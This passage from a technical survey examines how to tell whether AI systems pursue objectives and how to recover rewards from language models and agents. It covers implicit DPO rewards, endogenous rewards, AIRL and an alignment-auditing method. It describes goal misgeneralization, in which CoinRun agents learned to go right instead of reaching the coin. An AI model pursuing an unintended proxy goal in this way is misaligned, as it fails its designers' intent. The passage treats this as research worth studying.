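**Compression.** Imagine a robot on a floor of 10,000 squares that can move in four directions. Listing its move on every square takes 2 bits per square, or 20,000 bits. If it always takes the shortest route to one target square, the target's location takes 14 bits. Even if a route-finding program takes another 5,000, the objective shortens the description by about three quarters. Real policies make exceptions, which the description has to include, so the condition is

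$$L(\text{planner}) + L(\text{objective}) + L(\text{exceptions}) < L(\text{list of moves}),$$

where $L$ is length in bits. Naming a square and the unexpected move there takes about 15 bits, so roughly 1,000 exceptions would use up the saving.

Unlike the inversion formula, this test can distinguish the route-following robot from an untrained network. The network's moves follow no target, and a reward that reproduces them needs about as many entries as the list itself. The network's architecture and the seed that generated its random weights could serve as a short description of it, but that description contains no objective.

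To test whether an objective describes a policy concisely, we must compare it with something like a list of moves. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no planner and reward together can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, so even an ideal planner would fail if compared with that program. The test measures how an objective compares with other descriptions people might use, and its result depends on which ones they allow.

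An observer can test an objective by fitting it to behavior in some situations and using it to predict behavior in others. Shah's utility function fails this test because the observer has to know what the system will do before working out what the function rewards. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" both yield predictions, which differ in a maze with blue doors. A failed prediction doesn't prove that the objective was wrong, because the system may lack information or make a mistake in pursuing it. The observer therefore needs to vary what the system knows as well as what would benefit it.

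**Editing.** The observer changes the part of the policy thought to encode the objective and checks whether behaviour changes to match. A change in behaviour isn't enough by itself, since replacing "recharge" with "search" in the two-row table also changes what the robot does, but only in that row. If the route-following robot stores its target, an engineer can move the target to the opposite corner of the floor with one small edit, which changes the best move on nearly every square. A robot that stores a list of moves would need thousands of separate edits to do the same.

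An edit may also change a belief rather than the objective. The planning robot searches at low charge if rescue carries no penalty, but also if it wrongly believes that searching is safe. One could tell these apart by offering the robot an option that is certain to end in rescue. The robot with the altered belief would still avoid that option.

The tests give different verdicts on simple systems.

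| System | Compression | Prediction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | No objective helps | None without running the network | No encoding to edit |
| Thermostat | No gain over "heat when below 65" | Good in new weather, wrong if the heater starts cooling | Turning the dial changes the room's temperature |
| Complete table of optimal chess moves | Enormous gain | Good in every legal position, wrong if the rules change | Each edit changes one move |
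| Planner with correct information | Large gain if it faces many situations | Good, even if the rules change | One edit redirects many choices |

The two sides disagree most sharply about the chess table. Its moves serve winning as well as any moves could, so Dennett's approach counts winning as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues would say that the objective belonged to whatever computed the table. The disagreement makes no difference to someone about to play against the table, but it matters if the rules change so that stalemate counts as a win, because the table will keep making the moves computed for the old rules.

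The thermostat is a harder case because it does fairly well on the editing test. Turning its dial to 70 makes it heat the room to 70, as if its goal had changed. The dial sets the threshold of a rule, though, and the rule works only while the heater heats. If someone rewires the heater to cool, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. A system can therefore pass the editing test in ordinary conditions without being able to pursue the goal by other means.

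### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

They prefer this to an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues based on compression. A policy that makes one yes-or-no choice is too short for any objective to compress, but adaptation can still reveal an agent in that choice. The compression definition also depends only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent.

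The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding it. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
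|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

An experimenter changes one of these chances, gives the mouse many trials to learn about the change, and records whether its choice changes. To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter also cuts causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as the objectives those decisions serve, and they prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions.

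One assumption is that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation. This means the sign of the objective is still assumed, because a mouse trying to avoid the cheese would produce the same diagram.

The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its objective. Kenton and colleagues give a more consequential example from actor-critic learning. When the diagram includes all the variables, it has two agents: an actor that chooses whatever action the critic rates highest, and a critic that adjusts its ratings to match the actual reward. If one holds the critic fixed and changes how actions affect the world, the actor doesn't adapt. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's ratings has one agent, which pursues reward. The actor and critic together can therefore pursue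 reward even if the actor alone does not.

### In the policy or only in retraining

A trained policy usually has frozen weights. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is, in general, not an agent by their definition, although the process that trained it is. They treat the thermostat the same way. It doesn't adapt when the heater starts cooling, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

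The training process $T$ produces the policy $T(M)$, where $M$ is the way actions affect the world. Adaptation through retraining means that $T(M')$ differs from $T(M)$ when the world changes to $M'$. Adaptation in the policy means that the action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, I)$ change appropriately when the policy receives new information $I$ about how actions affect the world, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. After the dock breaks, the planner adapts in the policy, but the two-row table changes only through retraining.

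This distinction resolves some of the disagreement about reward. If engineers edit the reward function and train again, the resulting policy changes accordingly, so reward is an operative objective of the training process. Editing the function after training does not change the policy. Turner's claim is about the finished policy, and is consistent with the view that the training process optimizes reward.

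Including a policy's creation process in the analysis can reveal possible goal-directed behavior that examining the frozen policy alone could miss. Suppose a recommender system chooses content to maximize clicks as predicted by a model of its users, which engineers fitted to past clicks. If recommendations shifted people's opinions differently, the click data would differ, and so would the model and the resulting policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its utility depends only on predicted clicks.

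However, this makes the criterion easy to meet. A bottle cap and its designer, taken as one system, would also adapt if bottles had wider necks. That system's objective explains the cap's shape, but it gives no reason to expect the cap alone to adapt when the neck changes.

A policy with frozen weights can still adapt. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, learned to run their own optimization algorithms. A user can also tell a language model in its prompt that an action's consequences have changed. If the user says that the "save" button now deletes the file, the model may stop pressing it. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell them about such changes in ordinary language. By the same reasoning, a model that responds appropriately would count as an agent, at least for changes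 of that kind.

But a large enough table could contain a row for "the save button deletes the file". To show more than a memorized response, an experimenter would have to invent changes that are unlikely to appear in the training data, describe them without hinting at the right action, and see whether the model chooses different actions to reach the same outcome. If the model adapts only to familiar changes, the objective describes its behavior over that range, and the model would need retraining to adapt to other changes.

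## Benchmark tests of rewards read off language models

The log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference gives a reward to every possible answer, including those no rater compared during training. To test these rewards, researchers collect new pairs of answers, establish which answer in each is better, and count how often the better one gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%.

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two rewards is larger, so neither the unknown prompt term nor the choice of $\beta$ affects it. High accuracy on new pairs shows that the policy's probabilities carry information about which answers are better, but not that the sizes of the rewards are right or that the policy tends to write the answers it ranks highly.

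### Early comparisons

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 80 public models on pairs of responses covering chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. The best explicit reward model reached 89.0%. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model tuned with DPO, reached 76.1% through its implicit reward. On older collections of human preferences, the leading explicit models scored between 71% and 75%, while Tülu 2 scored 52.8%, barely better than chance.

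These models differed in size, starting point and training data, so the gap could have many causes. Some of the explicit models had also trained on other parts of the older collections, though some strong ones hadn't. A few DPO models did well on the trick questions, where Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2%, compared with 76.8% for the overall leader.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed most of these differences by training both kinds of reward from the same starting models on the same preferences. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of comparisons between the two on new pairs from the training source, and in more than 90% on pairs from other sources. The margins were modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

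A small gap in accuracy can still matter when engineers train on the reward. Lin and colleagues tuned a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, used either an explicit or an implicit reward to label pairs of its new answers, and tuned it again on those labels. Before this second stage, the model won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4. After two rounds of labelling and tuning, it won 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

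### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both an implicit and an explicit reward model, using the same loss and the same 2,000 pairs of chat answers. The explicit version computes its reward with one new linear layer on top of the network's final internal vector. Both versions ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly.

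To test the rewards, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 200 pairs of chat answers and translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 faithful. They also tested the rewards on mathematics and programming, which the training data didn't target. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models.

| Test pairs, after training on chat | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
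|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Programming | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but their chat results support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's score by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, and translation lowered the explicit reward's score about three times as much as the implicit reward's. The implicit reward was already worse on chat before any rewording. They answer that even the original test pairs are a change of wording, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words.

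Their second experiment gives better evidence. After training on pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH, both rewards ranked new pairs from that collection with 97% accuracy. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward scored 51.5%. The implicit reward had done far better on those pairs after training on chat. However, RewardBench pairs reference solutions with incorrect ones written by language models, so a reward could rank them well based on authorship rather than correctness.

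The result also doesn't depend on the extra linear layer. Razin and colleagues trained a third version that is shown the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Its probability of "Yes" is the reward. This version scored 71.4% on the original chat pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit reward. A language model's output probabilities can therefore make a fairly robust reward, though the reward is less robust when it is computed from the probability of the answer's own words.

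### Why implicit rewards follow the wording

The clearest demonstration used very short answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the preferred answers agreed with it ("A truthful reply is yes") while the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Both the explicit and the implicit reward learned this perfectly. On differently worded answers, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. This is so far below chance that it means the implicit reward had learned to prefer the wrong answer.

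Razin and colleagues explain this by calculating how one training step on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$. They simplify by holding the network's internal vectors fixed, so that only the last layer learns. For the explicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l) \rangle,$$

where $h(y)$ is the internal vector after the network has read the prompt and the answer, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger when the reward ranks the training pair wrongly. The words matter only through $h$. If the network represents "certainly" much like "yes", then raising the reward for "yes" raises it for "certainly" too.

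For the implicit reward, each token $\bar a$ of the other answer interacts with each token $a$ of the training answers. How strongly they interact depends on the similarity of the text before them, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\bar a = a] - p(\bar a) - \bar p(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,\bar p(v).$$

Here $p$ is the next-token distribution at the position in the training answer, $\bar p$ is the distribution at the position in the other answer, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and some third word 0.1. The sum is then 0.42. Between "yes" and "yes", $\rho$ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, but between "yes" and "certainly" it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Rewarding "yes" makes "certainly" less likely because the two words are alternatives for the same place in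 the sentence.

Tokens in the rejected answer have the opposite effect, so lowering "no" can raise "nope". If the text before "certainly" resembles the text before "yes" more than the text before "no", the reward for "certainly" falls, because the decrease from raising "yes" is larger than the increase from lowering "no". Likewise, the reward for "nope" rises if the text before it resembles the text before "no" more than the text before "yes". Together, these changes would produce the reversed ranking.

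The researchers also prove a result for single-token answers, again with fixed internal vectors. Training on "yes" and "no" changes only those two tokens' output vectors. The logits of "certainly" and "nope" don't change, and normalization shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount, so the two words' implicit rewards are always equal. The theorem predicts 50% accuracy in this case, not 2%, so it explains why the reward fails to generalize but not the full reversal. In the experiments, all the network's parameters could change, and the failure still occurred.

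The gap remained when Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) removed the reference model from the formula. It also remained when they computed the explicit reward from the internal vectors at every token instead of only the last. These checks used only one of the six models, but they make the competition between words the best current explanation. That explanation doesn't account for the implicit reward's advantage in programming, which they leave as an open question.

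### A reward that the policy almost never attains

Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward model may rank answers poorly because it is also a generator and has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a task involving Hamiltonian cycles, where recognizing a correct answer is much easier than writing one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. One can check a proposed route by looking up each step in the list of connections, but no known method finds such routes quickly in all large graphs.

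Pythia-1B, a small language model, was trained on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. Every graph came with one valid cycle and one invalid ordering of the points.

| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on training graphs | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking accuracy on 200 new graphs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid cycles written by the model | (cannot write) | 0 |

The researchers sampled one route for each training and test graph in each of three training runs, about 3,600 routes in all. None succeeded, so the model's average success rate is probably below 0.1%.

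An implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the policy rarely generates a correct one, because the reward measures a change in probability from the reference model. For example, a graph with ten points has 181,440 possible cycles. If only one is valid and the reference model generates cycles uniformly at random, it finds the valid cycle once in 181,440 attempts. If training multiplies that cycle's probability by $e \approx 2.72$ and the probabilities are then normalized, the valid cycle gets an implicit reward of 0.01 with the experiment's $\beta = 0.01$, and every other cycle gets almost exactly zero. This reward ranks every pair correctly, but the new policy still succeeds only once in about 67,000 attempts.

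The policy is also exactly optimal for that reward under the usual objective. Writing valid cycles more often would increase the reward, but it would increase the KL penalty by more. With the same reward and a penalty 12.1 times smaller, the optimal policy would write a valid cycle half the time. That policy would be hard to reach by training, since a model that almost never produces a valid cycle has almost no successes to learn from.

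The general theorem behind this states that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The last factor is constant, but with a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.01$ it is about $10^{43}$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The theorem is informative for small margins, which are enough for perfect ranking accuracy.

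The ranking task may also have been fairly easy. Each graph had on average 17 of its 45 possible connections, so if the invalid orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would have used connections that didn't exist. Orderings with a single bad step would be a harder test. Even so, the experiment separates what the model ranks highly from what it outputs. Its rankings could be described as showing that it "values" Hamiltonian cycles, but predictions of its output based on that description would be wrong every time.

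### Scores for single steps

Summing the token log-ratios over one line of a mathematical solution gives a score for that step. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used these scores as rewards for individual steps, taking them from a model trained only on whether complete solutions were correct. PRIME, a 2025 method, uses such scores as rewards during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the model that produces them.

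Labels on whole solutions can locate a mistake for the same reason they can assign credit to single tokens. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\beta = 1$. The soft value at any point is $\log(1 + 1.718\,p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of reaching a correct solution from that point. At the optimum, an intermediate step's score is the change in this value over that step.

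| Point in the solution | Reference model's chance of success | Soft value | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50% | 0.62 | |
| After a good first step | 90% | 0.93 | +0.31 |
| After a mistake | 5% | 0.08 | −0.85 |
| After the wrong final answer | 0% | 0 | −0.08 |

The mistake gets by far the worst score, although the engineer's reward depends only on the final answer. If training comes close to the optimum, the scores measure how much each step changed the reference model's prospects, so the mistake would score less badly with a stronger reference model that could recover from it. Since implicit rewards for whole answers depend heavily on wording, a correct step in unusual words might score badly too. Razin and colleagues discuss step-level rewards but didn't test them.

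### Rewards from ordinary language models

All the rewards so far came from models trained on preferences or on labels of correctness. Li and colleagues claim that this training is unnecessary, because any next-token predictor already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its reward the endogenous reward and extract it by applying the inversion formula to each token. If the temperature is 1 and the value at the end of the answer is zero, the token rewards sum to $\log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$, because the intermediate values cancel. Since $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the more probable of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher endogenous reward.

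One benchmark used to test rewards read off language models is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which checks whether reward models detect small errors and ignore style. In one example, an explicit reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gives 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Each answer in the benchmark comes in a short form, a detailed form and a detailed form with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate.

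| Accuracy on RM-Bench | Reported average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2% | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% |
| Best explicit model compared | 70.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% |
| Same language model asked to judge | 64.6% | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% |

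The reported averages put the endogenous reward 0.1 points ahead, but they appear to weight the four subjects differently. The endogenous reward leads 71.5% to 70.1% if every subject counts equally, but the explicit model leads 72.1% to 70.3% if every prompt does. The two seem about equally good overall, with the endogenous reward doing better only in chat. This is still impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model with no training as a reward model.

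Familiarity with accurate text, rather than preferences, could plausibly explain the chat result. Liu and colleagues produced the wrong chat answers by having GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct ones, and a model trained on a great deal of accurate text will usually assign the original a higher probability.

The results for style are harder to explain. Total log-probability falls with every added token, so it should strongly favour short answers. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the short style and 351 in the detailed one. Even if the short answer's tokens are three times as surprising on average, its total log-probability will be much higher. A reward based on that total would get almost every Easy comparison between a detailed and a short answer wrong, which would limit its chat accuracy to about 78%. The reported accuracy is 84.7%, and across all subjects the endogenous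 reward does far better on Easy comparisons than on Hard ones.

The benchmark scores therefore seem to depend on some further adjustment for length, such as averaging over tokens or discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ in the token rewards, the values no longer cancel, and an unweighted total gains an extra $(1-\gamma)V(s)$ at each later position. If $V$ comes from raw logits, the total again depends on the arbitrary logit shift. Either adjustment may improve the reward, but the result is no longer log-probability plus a prompt term.

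The endogenous reward also changes with the instructions given to the model. Li and colleagues supplied instructions for four fields, such as business or entertainment, and tested each version on preferences from all four. Each version scored between 63% and 77% on its own field and between 30% and 67% on the others. This flexibility is useful to engineers, but makes it hard to speak of a single reward inside the model.

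### What happens when a model trains on its own probabilities

Li and colleagues also prove error bounds for using this reward in reinforcement learning, under the same assumptions as their bound on comparisons. Again, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in a token's log-probability. For answers of $H$ tokens, the language model's shortfall in true reward is at most of order $H^2\varepsilon$, while that of a policy that maximizes the endogenous reward is at most of order $H\varepsilon$. With 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10 and $H\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

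The first bound is quadratic because errors compound in imitation. A mistake at any of the $H$ steps can lead the model into unfamiliar text, where it may lose reward on all the remaining steps. The second approach makes a small error in the reward of each token, and $H$ such errors add up to $H\varepsilon$. But both results are upper bounds, and a model can perform much better than its bound, so they don't prove that the second policy is better in any particular case.

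It helps to work out which policy the theorem describes. The language model is already soft-optimal for its endogenous reward, so reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of the same weight would return the model unchanged. Any change has to come from dropping or reducing the bonus. Without it, the best policy always writes the single most probable text. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the original model $\hat\pi$, the optimum is

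$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \hat\pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Li and colleagues set the KL weight to 0.01 in their experiment, which gives an exponent of 101. An answer that was 10% more probable than another becomes about 15,000 times more probable. Researchers use the term sharpening for this shift of probability towards answers that were already more probable, which leaves the ranking of answers by probability unchanged.

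Sharpening can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model writes a correct solution 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% of the time each. Sharpening makes it almost always correct. But if the model writes the correct solution 30% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, sharpening makes it almost always wrong. Sharpening whole texts can also discard the model's usual behaviour. In the earlier example, ten different texts beginning with A each had a probability of 8%, but the sharpened model would always write B, which it had originally written 20% of the time.

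The same reasoning explains why Li and colleagues say repeating the procedure is useless. The new policy is already optimal both for the reward it trained on and for the reward extracted from it. Their claim holds exactly if the first round reaches the single most probable text, because there is then nothing left to sharpen. With a KL penalty, a second round would sharpen the policy further, raising the exponent from 101 to 10,201, but would still add no information about which answers are good.

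### The gain in mathematics

In the experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with rewards from a frozen copy of the same model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Minerva | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| Average | 33.0% | 38.8% |

The paper presents this as confirmation of the theorem. The theorem predicts sharpening, so sharpening is an alternative explanation only to the broader claim that the model holds a reward for good reasoning. Sampling the original model at a very low temperature, or taking the most common of many answers, could show how much sharpening contributes. The published comparison used a temperature of 0.6 for both models, which sharpens the original only a little.

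Shorter answers may also explain part of the gain. In Li and colleagues' example, the original model failed to solve the problem, drifted into nonsense and started writing Python code. After training, it gave a short, clear solution. If the reward was close to total log-probability, every unnecessary token lowered it, and training would have taught the model to stop sooner. Training also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. A model that learns to finish its solutions can gain several points without getting better at judging them. A control run that rewarded only brevity would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

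*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that Qwen's mathematics models improved in reinforcement learning even when the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. Such rewards can't teach a model what a good solution is, so the training must bring out abilities or habits the model already had. An average gain of 5.8 points in a model from this family is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reward. Showing that the endogenous reward contributed would require training the same model with random rewards under the same settings, finding a smaller gain, and repeating the comparison on a model from another family.

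## Experiments that try to recover a known training objective

To test whether a method recovers the reward used to train a policy, researchers choose a reward, train a policy on it, infer a reward from the policy's behaviour, and compare the inferred reward with the original. Benchmarks can show whether a recovered reward matches human judgments, but not whether the policy was trained on it.

These experiments can succeed in several ways. The recovered reward may match the training reward up to harmless changes, such as adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. It may only rank similar data in the same order as the training reward does. Or a new model trained on it may behave like the original, which can happen even if the recovered reward gets many of the differences in reward between outputs wrong.

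### Retraining an agent with a different body

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a demanding test: the recovered reward had to train a new agent after the environment changed. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy to imitate an expert, alongside a classifier that tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. As *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the expert is

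$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the optimal classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere, which requires $f = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the definition of $f$ gives the inversion formula for $\alpha = 1$, with $g$ as the reward and $h$ as the soft value function.

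The formula also permits $g = \log \pi$ and $h = 0$, which gives the log-probability reward, under which the can-collecting robot kept visiting its broken dock as often as before. AIRL can exclude this solution by restricting $g$ to depend only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment's dynamics meet certain conditions, $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines those conditions.

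This restriction is a substantial assumption, and it does not hold for the soft-optimal robot. Recharging always leads to a full battery, and searching does so half the time. If the reward depended only on the state, the log-probability of searching would therefore lie halfway between those of waiting and recharging, but it is far below both.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes transfer tests in which the agent's body or surroundings change, the goal stays the same, and the new agent gets no demonstrations. One such test disables two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". *f-IRL* (2020) lists the returns.

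| What the disabled ant receives | Return |
|---|---|
| A policy copied from the healthy ant | −29.9 |
| Reward recovered by AIRL | 130.3 |
| Reward recovered by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 145.5 |
| Reward recovered by f-IRL | 232.5 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy fails, while a policy trained on the AIRL reward earns 41% of the return of one trained on the true reward. The AIRL reward must therefore capture the goal at least partly independently of how the healthy body reached it. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because the f-IRL figure comes from its best run with up to 50 demonstrations, and the other figures are taken from an earlier table.

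### Reaching the coin or going right

Changing the environment helps identify the objective only if the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour in the new environment. In CoinRun, a video game, the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021), so "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted successful behaviour equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to miss it and run to the end of the level.

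"Go right" agreed with the training reward on every training level, so an observer who inferred it as the objective couldn't have discovered that the two differed by watching more levels of the same kind.

Even when the coin is moved, the agent's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent still got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

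A little variation of the right kind during training can prevent the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for it to find them anywhere at test time.

CoinRun also shows that an agent's objective can differ from the known training reward. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to go right. Researchers who scored a recovery method against the training reward would mark "go right" as wrong and "reach the coin" as correct, even though "go right" is the accurate description of the agent.

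### Toxicity as the known objective

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied this kind of experiment to language models. They used PPO to train two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier's score as the true reward. To recover this reward, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen base model to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with wrongly ordered pairs counting double.

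They report accuracies of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, although their abstract says "up to 85%". The abstract describes this as predicting human preferences, but the test was whether the reward could separate 250 comments labelled toxic from 250 labelled non-toxic. The error breakdown in the appendix suggests a lower accuracy of 74.6% for the smaller model, which caught 50% of toxic comments and passed 99.2% of non-toxic ones.

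The source of the training examples matters more. The method requires non-toxic outputs from the tuned model and toxic outputs from the untuned one. But in the main experiment, both kinds seem to have come from 1,500 labelled internet comments, used as a stand-in for perfect demonstrations. If so, the reward model was a toxicity classifier trained on human labels, and its accuracy is weak evidence of what the tuned model had learned. With demonstrations from models whose tuning had largely failed, the 70-million-parameter reward model scored 50%, the same as guessing.

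A smaller demonstration used the models' own outputs. Pythia completed sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", and tuning eliminated toxic adjectives. The reward inferred from the change in its completions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true reward, so it only roughly recovered the ranking.

A reward that works well as a classifier can still be far from the true reward on individual sentences. For example, removing the insult from one comment about a Wikipedia page raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The reward from the 410-million-parameter model rose from −8.74 to −2.27, but the one from the smaller model barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39.

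Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward during one 60-epoch run. Eight of them classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Because every version came from the same run, these differences more likely reflect how little the data constrain the scores than a range of plausible human preferences, which is how the researchers interpret them.

### A classifier of tuned and untuned outputs

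Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do compare the outputs of tuned and untuned models. They used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and again tuned them against a toxicity classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt $x$, generate a short continuation $y^+$ from the tuned model and another, $y^-$, from the untuned model.
2. Represent each text by the average of a frozen model's internal vectors, $\phi(y)$.
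3. Assume a linear reward, $R_w(y) = w \cdot \phi(y)$, and a Bradley–Terry preference for the tuned output, $\sigma(R_w(y^+) - R_w(y^-))$.
4. Start from a normal distribution over the weights centred on zero, $p(w)$, and find the normal distribution $q(w)$ that best describes them given the data $\mathcal{D}$.

The last step maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(y_i^+) - \phi(y_i^-)]\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)).$$

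The first term favours weights that identify the tuned output, and the second penalizes moving away from the starting distribution.

Suppose the only feature is whether a text contains an insult. In ten pairs where exactly one text had an insult, the untuned model wrote the insulting text eight times. The weight that fits these pairs best is $\log(2/8) = -1.39$. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the exact posterior over the weight peaks at −0.90 and has a standard deviation of about 0.57. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, it peaks at −1.38 with a standard deviation of 0.08.

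This method is Bayesian logistic regression. It trains a classifier to tell tuned outputs from untuned ones, so it is the same as an obvious baseline for inverse reinforcement learning.

There is a good reason to call its score a reward. Given one text from each model, an ideal classifier picks $y_1$ as the tuned one with probability

$$\sigma(\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_2)), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

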